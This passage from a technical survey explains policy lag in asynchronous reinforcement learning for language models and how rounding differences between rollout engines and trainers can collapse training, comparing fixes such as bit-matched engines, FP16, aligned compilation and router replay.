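The price is policy lag. By the time a long response is ready for training, the policy has already changed.

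### AReaL: a cap on staleness

*AReaL* (Fu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) assigns three-quarters of the GPUs to generation and the rest to training. Whenever the trainer produces new weights, the rollout engines pause, load them, recompute the KV cache for unfinished responses and resume generating. A single response can therefore contain tokens from several versions of the policy.

To limit the lag, AReaL starts a new response only if

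$$\left\lfloor \frac{N-1}{B} \right\rfloor \le i + \eta$$

Here $N$ is the number of responses so far, including the new one, $B$ is the number used in each training step, $i$ is the current version of the policy and $\eta$ is the maximum staleness. The brackets mean rounding down. With $B = 100$, $i = 10$ and $\eta = 4$, AReaL can start up to 1,500 responses in total. Training has already used 1,000, so at most 500 are in progress or waiting. With $\eta = 0$, at most one batch can be in progress or waiting, and it comes from the current policy, as in ordinary synchronous training. The trainer uses the oldest responses first.

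AReaL also changes PPO's objective. It clips relative to the policy just before the update instead of the older policy that generated the response, and corrects separately for the difference between the two policies.

Fu and colleagues trained reasoning models on maths and coding problems with automatically checked answers and responses of up to 32,000 tokens. The scores are percentages on the AIME 2024 maths competition for the two smaller models and on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, for the two larger ones:

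| Model | GPUs | Score before RL | Score, synchronous | Score, AReaL | Hours, verl | Hours, synchronous AReaL | Hours, AReaL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 128 | 29.3 | 42.0 | 42.2 | 33.6 | 41.0 | 14.8 |
| 7B | 192 | 54.3 | 63.0 | 63.1 | 52.1 | 57.7 | 25.4 |
| 14B | 256 | 53.4 | 56.7 | 58.1 | 44.4 | 48.8 | 21.9 |
| 32B | 384 | 57.4 | 61.2 | 61.0 | 46.4 | 51.1 | 31.1 |

Accuracy held up well. The advertised speed-up of 2.77 times compares AReaL with its own synchronous version on the smallest model. Against verl, the gain is 2.3 times for the smallest model and 1.5 times for the largest. Verl's hours in this comparison are estimated from its measured throughput. The advantage can also shrink when responses are shorter, as they often are in RLHF on ordinary conversation.

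A test with the 1.5B model shows how much staleness training can tolerate. These are its AIME 2024 scores:

| Maximum staleness | Ordinary PPO | AReaL's objective |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.0 | not needed |
| 1 | 41.8 | 42.1 |
| 2 | 40.0 | 41.8 |
| 4 | 23.3 | 42.2 |
| 8 | 35.7 | 41.0 |
| 16 | 35.8 | 38.7 |
| No limit | 34.0 | 36.9 |

With AReaL's objective, a staleness of up to 8 lowered the score by at most one point. Ordinary PPO did much worse at a staleness of 4 or more. Its lowest score was at 4, though, rather than at 16 or with no limit, so chance probably affected that run. Throughput was 129,000 tokens per second without staleness and at least 269,000 with some, so allowing even a little staleness brings much of the speedup.

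### PipelineRL: new weights in the middle of a response

PipelineRL sends new weights to the rollout engines after every update, even in the middle of generation. Unlike AReaL, it keeps the old KV cache, which saves time but means that the new weights are used with keys and values computed by old ones. In a test with lags of up to 32 updates, keeping the cache made the output diverge only slightly more from the current policy's than recomputing it did.

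PipelineRL has no fixed cap on staleness. The lag depends on how long generation takes compared with training:

$$g_{\max} = \lceil t_{\text{gen}} / t_{\text{train}} \rceil$$

If the longest response takes 300 seconds to generate and each update takes 60, the response's first tokens come from weights that are five updates old by the time training uses them, while its last tokens come from nearly current weights. Moving GPUs from generation to training shortens each update and so increases this lag.

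The main experiment trained Qwen2.5 7B on maths problems with automatically checked answers, using 48 H100s for generation and 80 for training. Piché and colleagues compared PipelineRL with conventional training that generated enough responses for 32 updates at a time, the most that stayed stable (training diverged with 64). PipelineRL reached the same reward about twice as fast, though the factor of two is approximate because they estimated the speed of the conventional run from a smaller set-up.

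Some tokens were more than 50,000 responses old, or about 49 updates, which was more than in any of the conventional runs. To see whether this made the data less useful, Piché and colleagues computed the effective sample size from the importance ratios $w_i$ of $N$ samples:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{N \sum_i w_i^2}$$

Four ratios of 1 give an ESS of 1, so all the data counts fully. Ratios of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 2.5 give 16/28 = 0.57, so the four samples are worth about 2.3 fresh ones. PipelineRL's ESS stayed close to that of a conventional run with eight updates per batch, probably because most of its tokens were much newer than the oldest. With larger batches, the final model solved 84.6% of the problems in MATH-500, a standard maths test. An earlier synchronous project, Open-Reasoner-Zero, reached about 82% from the same base model with more samples.

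There is less evidence on learned rewards. According to Piché and colleagues, Noukhovitch and colleagues studied asynchronous RLHF in 2024 and found that DPO tolerates old responses better than methods such as PPO.

### Old responses and short responses

Later systems limit staleness in different ways. *Part II* (2025) describes ROLL Flash, which limits the gap between the current policy and the version that started a response. RadixArk checks each group of responses when the trainer collects it, and drops the group if its oldest token is too old. Dropping a group wastes the GPU time used to generate it, and a limit based on the oldest token is most likely to exclude long responses because they span more updates.

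*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) distinguishes the lag that builds up while the policy writes a response from the lag while the finished response waits for the trainer. Waiting lag was high in runs with a persistent backlog. Adding generation GPUs would only lengthen such a backlog, so engineers need to know which kind of lag they have. Using separate sets of GPUs for generation and training also adds some lag, about one step on average in a comparison in *KnitTrans* (2026).

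Asynchronous training can also bias the training data. Short responses finish first, so the first batches contain too many of them, and the policy may learn a false link between length and reward. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes this problem in the developer's training system, which accounts for both length and staleness when choosing a batch.

### Staleness multiplied by the learning rate

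A lag of eight updates is more harmful if each update is large. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, tested this by varying the learning rate and the number of updates $S$ between weight transfers. They used ordinary GRPO without any correction for staleness, on maths problems with automatically checked answers. Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters gave the same results. The table shows the update at which the reward collapsed:

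| Learning rate | S = 8 | S = 16 | S = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁷ | stable | 160 | 160 |
| 10⁻⁷ | stable | stable | 320 |

Whether a run collapsed depended on $S$ times the learning rate. Every run with a product of 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ or less was stable, and every run at 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more collapsed. Further runs at $S = 32$ narrowed the boundary to between 2.56 and 3.2 × 10⁻⁶. Doubling the time between transfers therefore requires halving the learning rate.

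The time of the collapse depended only on the learning rate, and the product of the two was always 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. Qwen3 8B, which Song and colleagues tested only at $S = 16$, followed the same rule with a product twice as large. An engineer who lowers the learning rate after a collapse may therefore only delay the next one. At $S = 16$, lowering the rate from 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁷ allows five times as many updates before the same failure.

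Song and colleagues suggest an explanation based on the optimiser. AdamW moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so the distance between the old policy and the current one is at most proportional to the lag times the learning rate. If the error caused by this distance pushes the policy further in the direction it was already moving, the drift sustains itself. Its speed then depends only on the learning rate, so the policy leaves the region where its updates are reliable once the learning rate, summed over steps, reaches a fixed total. This explanation relies on strong assumptions, and they don't claim that it proves the rule.

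The exact match in the table partly reflects coarse measurement, since a collapse was detectable only at a weight transfer. At $S = 32$, a value of 32 means the collapse happened sometime in the first 32 updates. Most settings also had only one random seed.

The boundary doesn't carry over to other set-ups. Piché and colleagues' conventional run made 32 updates per batch at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, a product of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. That is ten times the level at which the Llama runs collapsed, yet the run remained stable enough to serve as their baseline. It used a different model and algorithm, and it corrected for old responses with importance weights. A practical approach is to find the boundary for each set-up with a few short runs, then test the chosen setting for as long as the real run will last.

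### The compute bill for a large run

In Fu and colleagues' table, a whole run took about 1,900 GPU-hours for the 1.5B model (128 GPUs for 14.8 hours) and about 11,900 for the 32B model, or roughly 200 per training step. Khatri and colleagues used 100,000 GPU-hours on an 8-billion-parameter model, so the length of a run can affect total compute more than the size of the model does.

The newest figure for a very large model comes from RadixArk's September 2026 report on training GLM-5.2, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 40 billion of its 744 billion parameters for each token. RadixArk trained it on coding problems in a computer terminal, with rewards from the environment. With fully asynchronous training on 64 Nvidia GB300 GPUs, the median step took 263 seconds, or 4.7 GPU-hours.

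That is much less than the 200 GPU-hours per step for a 32B model, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. A step has no standard size, the GB300 is a much faster GPU than the H800s in the AReaL runs, and the median covers only the first 30 measured steps. If responses grow longer during training, as they often do on reasoning tasks, later steps will take more GPU-hours.

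## Rounding differences that make training collapse

The rollout engine and the trainer give the same token slightly different probabilities because they round the same calculation differently. This training-inference mismatch alone can make a run collapse. It occurs even in synchronous runs, which avoid policy lag by waiting for new weights before generating each batch.

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) published what seems to be the first detailed report of the mismatch in August 2025. They trained Qwen2.5-32B with vLLM, a popular open-source rollout engine, and FSDP, a trainer that comes with PyTorch. With identical weights, vLLM gave some tokens a probability of 1 and FSDP gave the same tokens a probability of 0. Rounding alone probably can't explain a gap that wide. At the time, vLLM also couldn't report the adjusted probabilities it had sampled from, which added to the difference. Some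 engineers had already run into the problem. In June 2025, the Chinese company MiniMax had described a model that used 32-bit arithmetic in its output layer. In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) call this an early attempt to reduce the mismatch.

### A sum that depends on the order of addition

The gap between neighbouring BF16 numbers is 1/128 just above 1 and doubles every time the numbers double, so between 256 and 512 it is 2. The number 257 therefore doesn't exist in BF16. It lies exactly halfway between 256 and 258, and the standard rule for ties rounds it to 256. Adding 1 twice then gives a different result from adding 2 once:

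$$(256 + 1) + 1 \;\to\; 256 + 1 \;\to\; 256, \qquad\qquad 256 + (1 + 1) \;\to\; 256 + 2 \;=\; 258$$

Unlike ordinary addition, floating-point addition isn't associative in any format, so grouping the same numbers differently can change their total. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Horace He and his colleagues added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

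GPUs reduce the error by keeping running totals in FP32, where both sums above come to 258. The program then usually rounds the final total back to BF16 for the next operation, which can magnify a tiny difference. For example, if two orders of addition give 256.99997 and 257.00003, which are two FP32 steps apart, rounding to BF16 turns them into 256 and 258.

A language model repeats such sums through dozens of layers, and the last layer gives every possible next token a score. BF16 numbers near 20 are 0.125 apart. If two tokens both score 20 in one program, each has a probability of 0.5 (ignoring all other tokens). If one of them rounds to 20.125 in the other program, its probability becomes 0.53. That token's probabilities in the two programs differ by a factor of 1.06 before training has changed any weights. More precise arithmetic in this last layer was one of the changes that raised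 the ceiling in Khatri and colleagues' first comparison.

### Why the two programs add in different orders

A GPU carries out each operation with a kernel, a small program written for that operation. For a long sum, a kernel may split the numbers into pieces, add up each piece on a different part of the GPU at the same time, and then combine the results. It uses whichever split is fastest, which depends on the batch.

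With a large batch, each GPU core can compute the whole sum for one row of data. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so a well-tuned kernel splits each sum among several cores, which changes the order of addition. The numbers computed for one response therefore depend on how many other responses the GPU is processing. The rollout engine and the trainer rarely work on batches of the same shape, because the engine generates one token at a time and its batch shrinks as short responses finish, while the trainer processes all the tokens of a finished response together.

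Thinking Machines tested the effect of batching by sending the same question about Richard Feynman to Qwen3-235B 1,000 times. The model always chose the most probable token, so the answers should have been identical, but there were 80 different ones. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". The forward pass of a language model normally contains no operation whose result depends on the order in which GPU cores finish, though many engineers blame such differences on that order. With batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

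Tensor parallelism also changes the order of addition because it splits sums across GPUs. A trainer that splits a sum into eight pieces and a rollout engine that splits it into two will add the same numbers in different orders. Sheng and colleagues used these layouts because they were fast. Pipeline parallelism doesn't change the order, since it moves whole layers without splitting any sum, as Jiang (2026) explains in *IsoExec*.

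For some newer models, the trainer and the rollout engine use different algorithms. Qwen3.5, for example, has layers that carry a running summary of the text. The trainer normally computes these layers in parallel chunks, while the rollout engine computes them token by token. The two algorithms are mathematically equivalent, but Jiang found that individual numbers in a layer's output differed by as much as 0.25.

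In mixture-of-experts models, rounding can also change which experts the router picks. *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares the token scores from the two programs. In a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, the differences were small and bounded, about what BF16 rounding would produce. In a mixture-of-experts model, most differences were just as small, but a few were very large. Large differences were more common when the two programs had chosen different experts in more layers.

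The same difference in scores affects some tokens far more than others. Write $p$ for the trainer's probability of the sampled token, $q$ for the rollout engine's, and $\varepsilon$ for the difference between their log-odds. Yu and colleagues show that

$$\frac{p}{q} = p + (1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the ratio is 1.006 for a token with $p = 0.99$, 1.32 for one with $p = 0.5$, and 1.64 for one with $p = 0.01$. They found that the typical size of $\varepsilon$ hardly depends on the model's confidence. The probability mismatch is therefore concentrated where the model is undecided, which is also where reinforcement learning has the most to change.

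Some causes of training-inference mismatch are unrelated to rounding. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) mentions rollout engines that sample from a shortened list of likely tokens but report probabilities for the full list. Converting a response to text and back can also split the same words into different tokens. Engineers can configure the system to avoid both problems by reporting probabilities from the distribution the engine sampled from and passing the original tokens to the trainer.

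### Why the errors don't average out

Random noise in a gradient usually does limited harm because it cancels over many samples. The mismatch changes how often each token appears in the training data, so the errors it causes cancel less easily.

Take a position with two possible tokens, A and B, that are equally good and both have an advantage of 1. The trainer gives A a probability of 0.5 and the rollout engine gives it 0.52. With respect to A's log-odds, the slope of the sampled token's log-probability is 0.5 when the token is A and −0.5 when it is B. If the trainer's own probabilities governed the sampling, the average push would be

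$$0.5 \times 0.5 - 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0$$

which is right, since neither token is better. With the rollout engine's probabilities it is

$$0.52 \times 0.5 - 0.48 \times 0.5 = 0.02$$

so training makes A more likely for no good reason. If both advantages were −1, it would make A less likely. Li, Zhou and Lan, using a formula from Marek and Ryabinin, write the average update at a given position as

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\hat{A}\, s] = \mathbb{E}_q[\hat{A}]\;\mathbb{E}_q[s] + \text{Cov}_q(\hat{A}, s)$$

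where $s$ is the gradient of the token's log-probability and the subscript $q$ means that the rollout engine chose the tokens. The covariance contains the useful signal about which token is better. The first term, the drift, would be zero without a mismatch. With one, it pulls the trainer towards the rollout engine's probabilities wherever a response is going better than average, and pushes it away wherever a response is going worse.

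GRPO's advantages average zero over a group of responses, but not at every position. After a mistake, most continuations lead to a wrong answer, so the expected advantage is negative. Li, Zhou and Lan also found that the numerical part of the mismatch stays roughly constant during training, whereas policy lag grows with every update until the engine gets new weights. A constant error can bias the updates in much the same way for hundreds of steps.

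The difference grows with the length of the response. Suppose the two programs' log-probabilities for each token typically differ by 0.01, with random signs. If these errors are independent, their total grows with the square root of the number of tokens. Over 300 tokens the total is about 0.17, so the programs' probabilities for the whole response differ by a factor of about 1.2. Over 8,192 tokens the total is about 0.9 and the factor is about 2.5.

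### A rollout engine that matches the trainer bit for bit

It is hard to show that the mismatch caused a collapse because many other things can cause one, such as a poor learning rate, a flawed reward or old responses. The most direct test comes from *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (Zhong et al., ByteDance, May 2026). The paper introduces VeXact, a rollout engine that gives every token the same probability as FSDP does, down to the last bit. A run with VeXact and a run with vLLM can then use the same data, algorithm and settings, so that the mismatch is the only difference.

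To do this, they used the same model implementation and kernels in both programs. Those kernels fix how the GPU divides each operation and the order in which it adds, whatever the batch size. They also turned off a common speed-up that splits the attention calculation for a long response into parts.

With ordinary engines the average mismatch is small, but individual mismatches can be large. In one sentence from a maths solution by Qwen3 8B, vLLM's most probable next word after "The problem states" was "that", while the trainer, with the same weights, gave a probability of about 0.56 to a colon and a new paragraph. In the training runs with Qwen3-1.7B, the largest differences in log-probability within a batch came close to 1, meaning one program gave a token about 2.7 times the probability the other did.

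Zhong and colleagues first trained with REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm than PPO. It multiplies the gradient of each token's log-probability by the advantage, makes one update per batch and then discards the batch. It has no importance ratio or clipping to hide or distort the effect of the mismatch. Rewards came from checking maths answers.

The larger experiment used Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters that uses about 3 billion for each token. It ran on 64 H100 GPUs with responses of up to 20,480 tokens. The vLLM run improved for about 280 steps and then went into decline:

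| Reward | vLLM, before the decline | vLLM, after the decline | VeXact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training problems | 0.574 | 0.255 | 0.753 |
| Validation problems (AIME 2024) | 0.293 | 0.067 | 0.534 |

The VeXact run improved throughout. Its final score on the validation problems was eight times that of the vLLM run, and well above the vLLM run's peak before its decline.

The dense Qwen3-1.7B model showed the same pattern. With vLLM, both the reward and the size of the gradient became unstable, while training with VeXact was much steadier. A dense model has no router that could send tokens to the wrong expert, so ordinary rounding differences were enough to destabilise it.

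### Recomputing the old probabilities in the trainer

PPO and GRPO need each token's old probability to compute the importance ratio. The trainer can either process the finished responses once before the first update and store its own probabilities (recomputation), or use the probabilities that the rollout engine reported (bypass).

Zhong and colleagues tried both with GRPO on Qwen3-1.7B, using four minibatches per batch and eight responses per prompt:

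| Engine and old probabilities | Training reward |
|---|---|
| VeXact (both sources are identical) | stays at about 0.93 |
| vLLM, recomputation | falls from 0.87 to about 0.40 in 650 steps, partly recovers, falls again after step 1,610 and is near zero after step 1,665 |
| vLLM, bypass | falls once, to about 0.4 |

Recomputation makes the ratio start at exactly 1, as PPO's design assumes. But the ratio then measures only how far the trainer has moved from its own earlier probabilities, not how far it differs from the rollout engine, which chose the tokens. Suppose the rollout engine gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the trainer gives it 0.4. The token appears in 60 of 100 responses, although the trainer's policy would have produced it in 40. Each appearance should therefore count as 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds. With recomputation the ratio is 0.4/0.4 = 1, so each appearance counts in full.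 Clipping can't correct this because a ratio of 1 is always within the clip range.

The distortion also depends on the sign of the advantage. For each token that wasn't clipped, Zhong and colleagues measured

$$C = -(\rho - 1)\,\hat{A}$$

which is how much the token's loss has changed since the ratio $\rho$ was 1. They computed it once with the rollout engine's old probability and once with the trainer's. Suppose a token has an advantage of −1, the rollout engine gave it a probability of 0.50, the trainer recomputed 0.45, and after one minibatch the trainer gives it 0.50. The rollout engine's figure makes the ratio 1 and $C$ zero. The trainer's figure makes the ratio 1.11 and $C$ 0.11. A token's gradient is proportional to its ratio, so the next update pushes this token down 11% harder than it otherwise would.

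In the vLLM run, $C$ stayed near zero when calculated with the rollout engine's probabilities. When calculated with the trainer's probabilities, its values for tokens with positive and negative advantages separated, and those for tokens with negative advantages shifted upward more. With VeXact, both sets of probabilities gave the same $C$. Recomputing the probabilities in the trainer had therefore added a systematic bias to the updates, which can build up over many steps.

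### Using the rollout engine's own probabilities

Bypass puts the correct probability in the denominator. In the example with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the ratio therefore starts at the correct weight of 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67.

Computing the ratio with the rollout engine's probabilities can cause tokens to be clipped before any update. If the trainer gives a token a probability of 0.65 and the rollout engine gave it 0.5, the ratio starts at 1.3. With a positive advantage and the usual clip range of 0.2, the token contributes nothing to the gradient because its ratio is above 1.2. Dropout causes the same problem, which is why the reproduction of OpenAI's summarisation model turned it off.

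Zhong and colleagues suggest a deeper reason why bypass fails. The gradient still comes from the trainer's calculation, so each update improves the probabilities as the trainer computes them, including its rounding errors. The new weights are then copied to the rollout engine, which rounds differently, and part of the improvement is lost. They tested this by recomputing the log-probabilities of earlier responses after each update. In the first ten steps of a run on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, 17.3% of the changes went against the token's advantage, making a good token less likely or a bad one more likely. With VeXact, every change went in the right direction.

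VeXact's perfect score is surprising because all tokens share the same weights, so updates for some tokens should sometimes push others the wrong way. The test also covered only ten steps, and the 17.3% figure doesn't measure how large the wrong changes were. Many could be tiny updates that rounding outweighed. The result supports the explanation but doesn't prove that these changes caused the later decline.

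The same gap affects the finished model. Qi and colleagues point out that users get their answers from an inference engine, not the trainer, so the weights that work best with the trainer's arithmetic may not be quite the best in use.

### Why the KL estimates stayed flat

Engineers often monitor the KL divergence between the updated policy and the policy from the start of the step, since a sudden rise suggests the updates are too large. Under recomputation, this measurement gave no early warning. The $k_1$ and $k_3$ estimates of the divergence stayed almost level for the first 700 steps, close to those of the VeXact run, while the reward was already falling.

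This happens because both probabilities in the estimate come from the trainer, so the comparison leaves out the rollout engine. Recomputation fails for the same reason. Averaging can also hide differences in $k_1$, because a token at 0.5 and another at −0.5 cancel out. Under bypass, where one of the two probabilities comes from the rollout engine, both estimates rose noticeably.

Other warning signs were unreliable too. In the REINFORCE runs, the loss and the gradient were clearly abnormal when the reward collapsed. In the GRPO run with recomputation, the reward fell long before the gradient spiked, and under bypass, the reward fell without any comparable spike in the loss.

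Comparing the rollout engine and the trainer directly is more informative, but it may still reveal the problem too late. In an earlier experiment by Thinking Machines, the KL divergence between the two programs spiked at about the same time as the reward crashed. The maximum difference per batch might work better than the average, which a few extreme tokens hardly change, but the published runs don't show whether the maximum would give enough warning.

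### Other experiments with matched arithmetic

Several groups have compared ordinary and matched training. The vLLM and TorchTitan teams describe one test in vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch*. Another comes from Fireworks AI's *Frontier Lab Training Infrastructure as a Service*, which advertises a matched training service, so its result deserves some suspicion. All of them used automatically checked answers:

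| Source | Model and task | Ordinary engine | Matched engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines | Qwen2.5-VL 8B, maths | collapsed, with a loss spike around step 318 | trained smoothly |
| vLLM | Qwen3 1.7B, school maths | lower reward over 100 steps | higher reward over 100 steps |
| Fireworks AI | GLM-5.2, number puzzles | fell from about 0.9 to under 0.2 around step 20 | stayed healthy |
| Jiang | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, maths | no meaningful difference over 50 steps | no meaningful difference over 50 steps |

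Jiang's result is the main evidence on the other side, but 50 steps is a short run. In the VeXact study, the model most like Jiang's improved for 280 steps before it declined. Li, Zhou and Lan also trained a 600-million-parameter model for 40 steps with ordinary BF16 vLLM without trouble, and its accuracy rose from 8.2% to 46.5%. Many short runs seem able to tolerate the mismatch. The Fireworks AI run collapsed much sooner, but its model is far larger.

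*Beyond Precision* (2026) instead treats the mismatch as an optimisation problem that a simple learning-rate schedule can fix. This may be compatible with the VeXact study. Removing the mismatch prevented the collapse at the settings that Zhong and colleagues used, but smaller steps might also have prevented it.

The VeXact study also has limits. It tested only maths tasks. Its dense models had only 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, and its one larger model used about 3 billion at a time. The GRPO result held across three random seeds, a second dataset and a small Llama model, but the REINFORCE runs seem to have used a single seed each.

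### What this means for learned rewards

With a learned reward model, the mismatch would arise in the same way, because the two programs compute their token probabilities before the reward model scores the response. The damage might be smaller, since answers in ordinary conversation are much shorter than the 8,192 to 20,480 tokens allowed in the VeXact runs, and errors would accumulate over fewer tokens. A KL penalty would also limit how far a biased update can move the policy, at least if both probabilities in the penalty come from the same program. Otherwise the penalty would include the mismatch and be nonzero even at the start of the run, when the policy and the reference model are identical.

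A learned reward model adds its own rounding differences, because its score for a response can change slightly depending on the batch. The setup in verl's *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training* therefore runs the reward model on one sequence at a time, which is slower than batching. A checker that compares a final answer with the correct one doesn't have this problem.

### The price of matching

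Matched kernels can't always use the fastest method for a given batch, so they cost time. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) measured this for SGLang, another open-source rollout engine:

| Source | What it timed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines | generating 1,000 responses with Qwen3 8B | 42 seconds instead of 26 (55 before improving one kernel) |
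| LMSYS | generation with SGLang | mostly 25% to 45% slower, 34% on average |
| vLLM | a whole training run | 2.4 times as long |
| Jiang | a whole training step | 1,534 seconds instead of 1,225, or 25% longer |

The first two rows cover only batch-invariant generation, which makes a rollout engine consistent with itself but doesn't make it match a trainer. Jiang's 25% is the most encouraging figure because it includes full matching, for a mixture-of-experts model on eight GPUs. His system has to match every kernel in both programs and check at run time that they stay matched. An unusual architecture can slow training much more. For the layers in Qwen3.5 that keep a running summary, using the token-by-token algorithm everywhere made training take 4.4 times as long per layer, and Jiang had to design a new algorithm to reduce that to 1.4 times.

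## Competing repairs for the rounding mismatch

Making the rollout engine match the trainer bit for bit prevents the collapse but slows training. Other repairs slow training less. They reduce the mismatch without removing it, reweight the gradient to account for it, or make the updates smaller. Researchers disagree about the cause. Some blame the number format, some the bias that the mismatch adds to every update, and others the updates themselves. All the training runs in these experiments used automatically checked answers.

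### FP16 instead of BF16

Qi and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the BF16 format, whose coarse rounding often turns a tiny difference between the two programs into a much larger one. FP16 rounds in finer steps, so both programs are more likely to arrive at the same number.

The drawback of FP16 is its narrower range, which can cause small gradients to round to zero. Loss scaling prevents this by multiplying the loss by a large factor before the backward pass, which multiplies every gradient by the same factor. The gradients are then divided by that factor before the update. With a factor of 65,536, a gradient of 0.00000001 becomes 0.00066, which FP16 can store. The trainer raises the factor when no gradient has overflowed for a while and lowers it as soon as one does. This requires a check across all GPUs before every update, and BF16 became popular partly because it doesn't need one.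 Qi and colleagues think range matters less in reinforcement learning because pretraining has already settled how large a model's weights and activations are.

When a 1.5-billion-parameter model answered competition maths questions, the gap between the two programs' probabilities for whole responses was about 24 times smaller in FP16. The model's scores on those questions hardly depended on the format, so FP16 doesn't make the model itself better at maths.

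For the training test, they kept 1,460 problems that the model had solved in 20% to 80% of 40 attempts. Every problem was within its reach, so a sound algorithm should get close to 100%. Where the table gives two figures, they come from two training libraries:

| Format and algorithm | Best training accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| BF16, GRPO | 73% and 84% | collapsed |
| BF16, GRPO with a capped correction for each token | 82% and 88% | collapsed |
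| BF16, GRPO that drops badly mismatched responses | 95% | stable but slow |
| FP16, simple policy gradient with exact correction | 99% | stable |

With FP16, the choice of algorithm made almost no difference. Training was also stable with BF16 in the trainer and FP32 in the rollout engine, but generation took nearly three times as long. FP16 helped a 14-billion-parameter dense model and a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model too. With LoRA, the BF16 run collapsed after about 600 steps, while the FP16 run stayed stable.

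Qi and colleagues accept that extremely large models might overflow FP16's range. Other teams have had less success with FP16. Yu and colleagues trained three mixture-of-experts models in FP16, and none beat the average score of an uncorrected BF16 run by as much as 0.3 points. Their BF16 runs hadn't collapsed, so FP16 had little to prevent. More precise arithmetic also can't guarantee that the router picks the same experts in both programs.

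### A 32-bit output layer and a fixed order of addition

MiniMax's 32-bit output layer raises the precision of only the last calculation. Adjacent FP32 scores near 20 are only 0.000002 apart, so the rounding of the final scores practically disappears, but the layer's inputs still carry the errors of all earlier layers. Qi and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which this change failed to prevent a collapse, and *Beyond Precision* reaches the same conclusion. The change raised the ceiling in Khatri and colleagues' first comparison, so it may still be worth making.

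Batch-invariant kernels aren't enough by themselves if the engine and the trainer split the model across different numbers of GPUs. Zhong and colleagues cite a remedy that adds numbers in a tree:

$$\big((a+b)+(c+d)\big)+\big((e+f)+(g+h)\big)$$

One GPU can compute the whole sum, two can compute one half each, and four can compute one pair each. The grouping is the same in every case, so the result is too. DeepSeek-V4 reportedly uses two attention kernels to reduce the time lost to a fixed order.

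### Rounding in the same places

Full agreement may be unnecessary. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (Ke, Cai and Wang, 2026) starts from a small setting that controls whether each program compiles the model. Compilation fuses several operations into one kernel, which can keep intermediate results in FP32 until the end. Separate kernels round each result to BF16 when they store it.

Suppose one operation gives 1.003 and the next multiplies it by 100. The fused kernel gets 100.3, which BF16 rounds to 100.5. The separate kernels first round 1.003 to 1, so they get 100.

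They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with compilation switched on or off separately in the trainer and the rollout engine. Both runs with matching settings were stable, and both runs with different settings improved for a while and then collapsed. When the trainer didn't use compilation, switching it off in the rollout engine too prevented the collapse, although this made none of the arithmetic more precise. This counts against the view that BF16's low precision is the root cause, because BF16 training worked well as long as both programs rounded in the same places.

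In the default set-up, vLLM compiles the model and the trainer doesn't. Ke and colleagues found three places where this changes the rounding: the RoPE path, which encodes a token's position, the SwiGLU activation in the feed-forward layers, and the normalisation after each layer's output joins the running total. They made the trainer keep FP32 there too. The table gives the average KL divergence per token between the two programs, in ten-thousandths:

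| Where the trainer keeps FP32 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (default) | 6.54 | 7.45 | 3.76 |
| RoPE path | 5.10 | 7.19 | 3.42 |
| SwiGLU | 6.17 | 7.62 | 4.17 |
| All three places | 4.87 | 6.77 | 3.29 |

Extra precision in SwiGLU alone widened the gap for both Qwen3 models, so higher precision doesn't always help.

The default set-up collapsed with all four models in the training test, and aligning the RoPE path alone prevented every collapse. That change had cut the average divergence for Qwen3 1.7B by only 3.4%, so the average is a poor guide to which mismatches are dangerous. One possible reason is that the values in these three places cluster at particular positions between neighbouring BF16 numbers. Their rounding errors might then lean in one direction instead of cancelling out, though this measurement doesn't prove that they caused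 the collapses. All four models belong to the Qwen family, and none uses a mixture of experts.

### Replaying the router's choices

Mixture-of-experts models need an additional repair because a rounding difference can change which experts process a token. In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 maths problems, then ran the same text through the trainer. About 10% of the routers' decisions differed. The model has a router in each of its 48 layers, so 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer.

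Their method, Rollout Routing Replay (R3), records the experts that the rollout engine chose and makes the trainer use the same ones. The trainer still computes how much weight each expert gets:

$$g_i = \frac{I_i\, e^{s_i}}{\sum_j I_j\, e^{s_j}}$$

Here $s_i$ is the trainer's router score for expert $i$, and $I_i$ is 1 if the rollout engine chose that expert and 0 otherwise. Suppose the trainer scores three experts 2.00, 1.01 and 1.00 and would pick the first two. In the rollout engine, rounding swaps the order of the last two scores, so it picks the first and third. With R3, the trainer also uses the first and third, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27. These weights depend on the trainer's scores, so the router can still learn.

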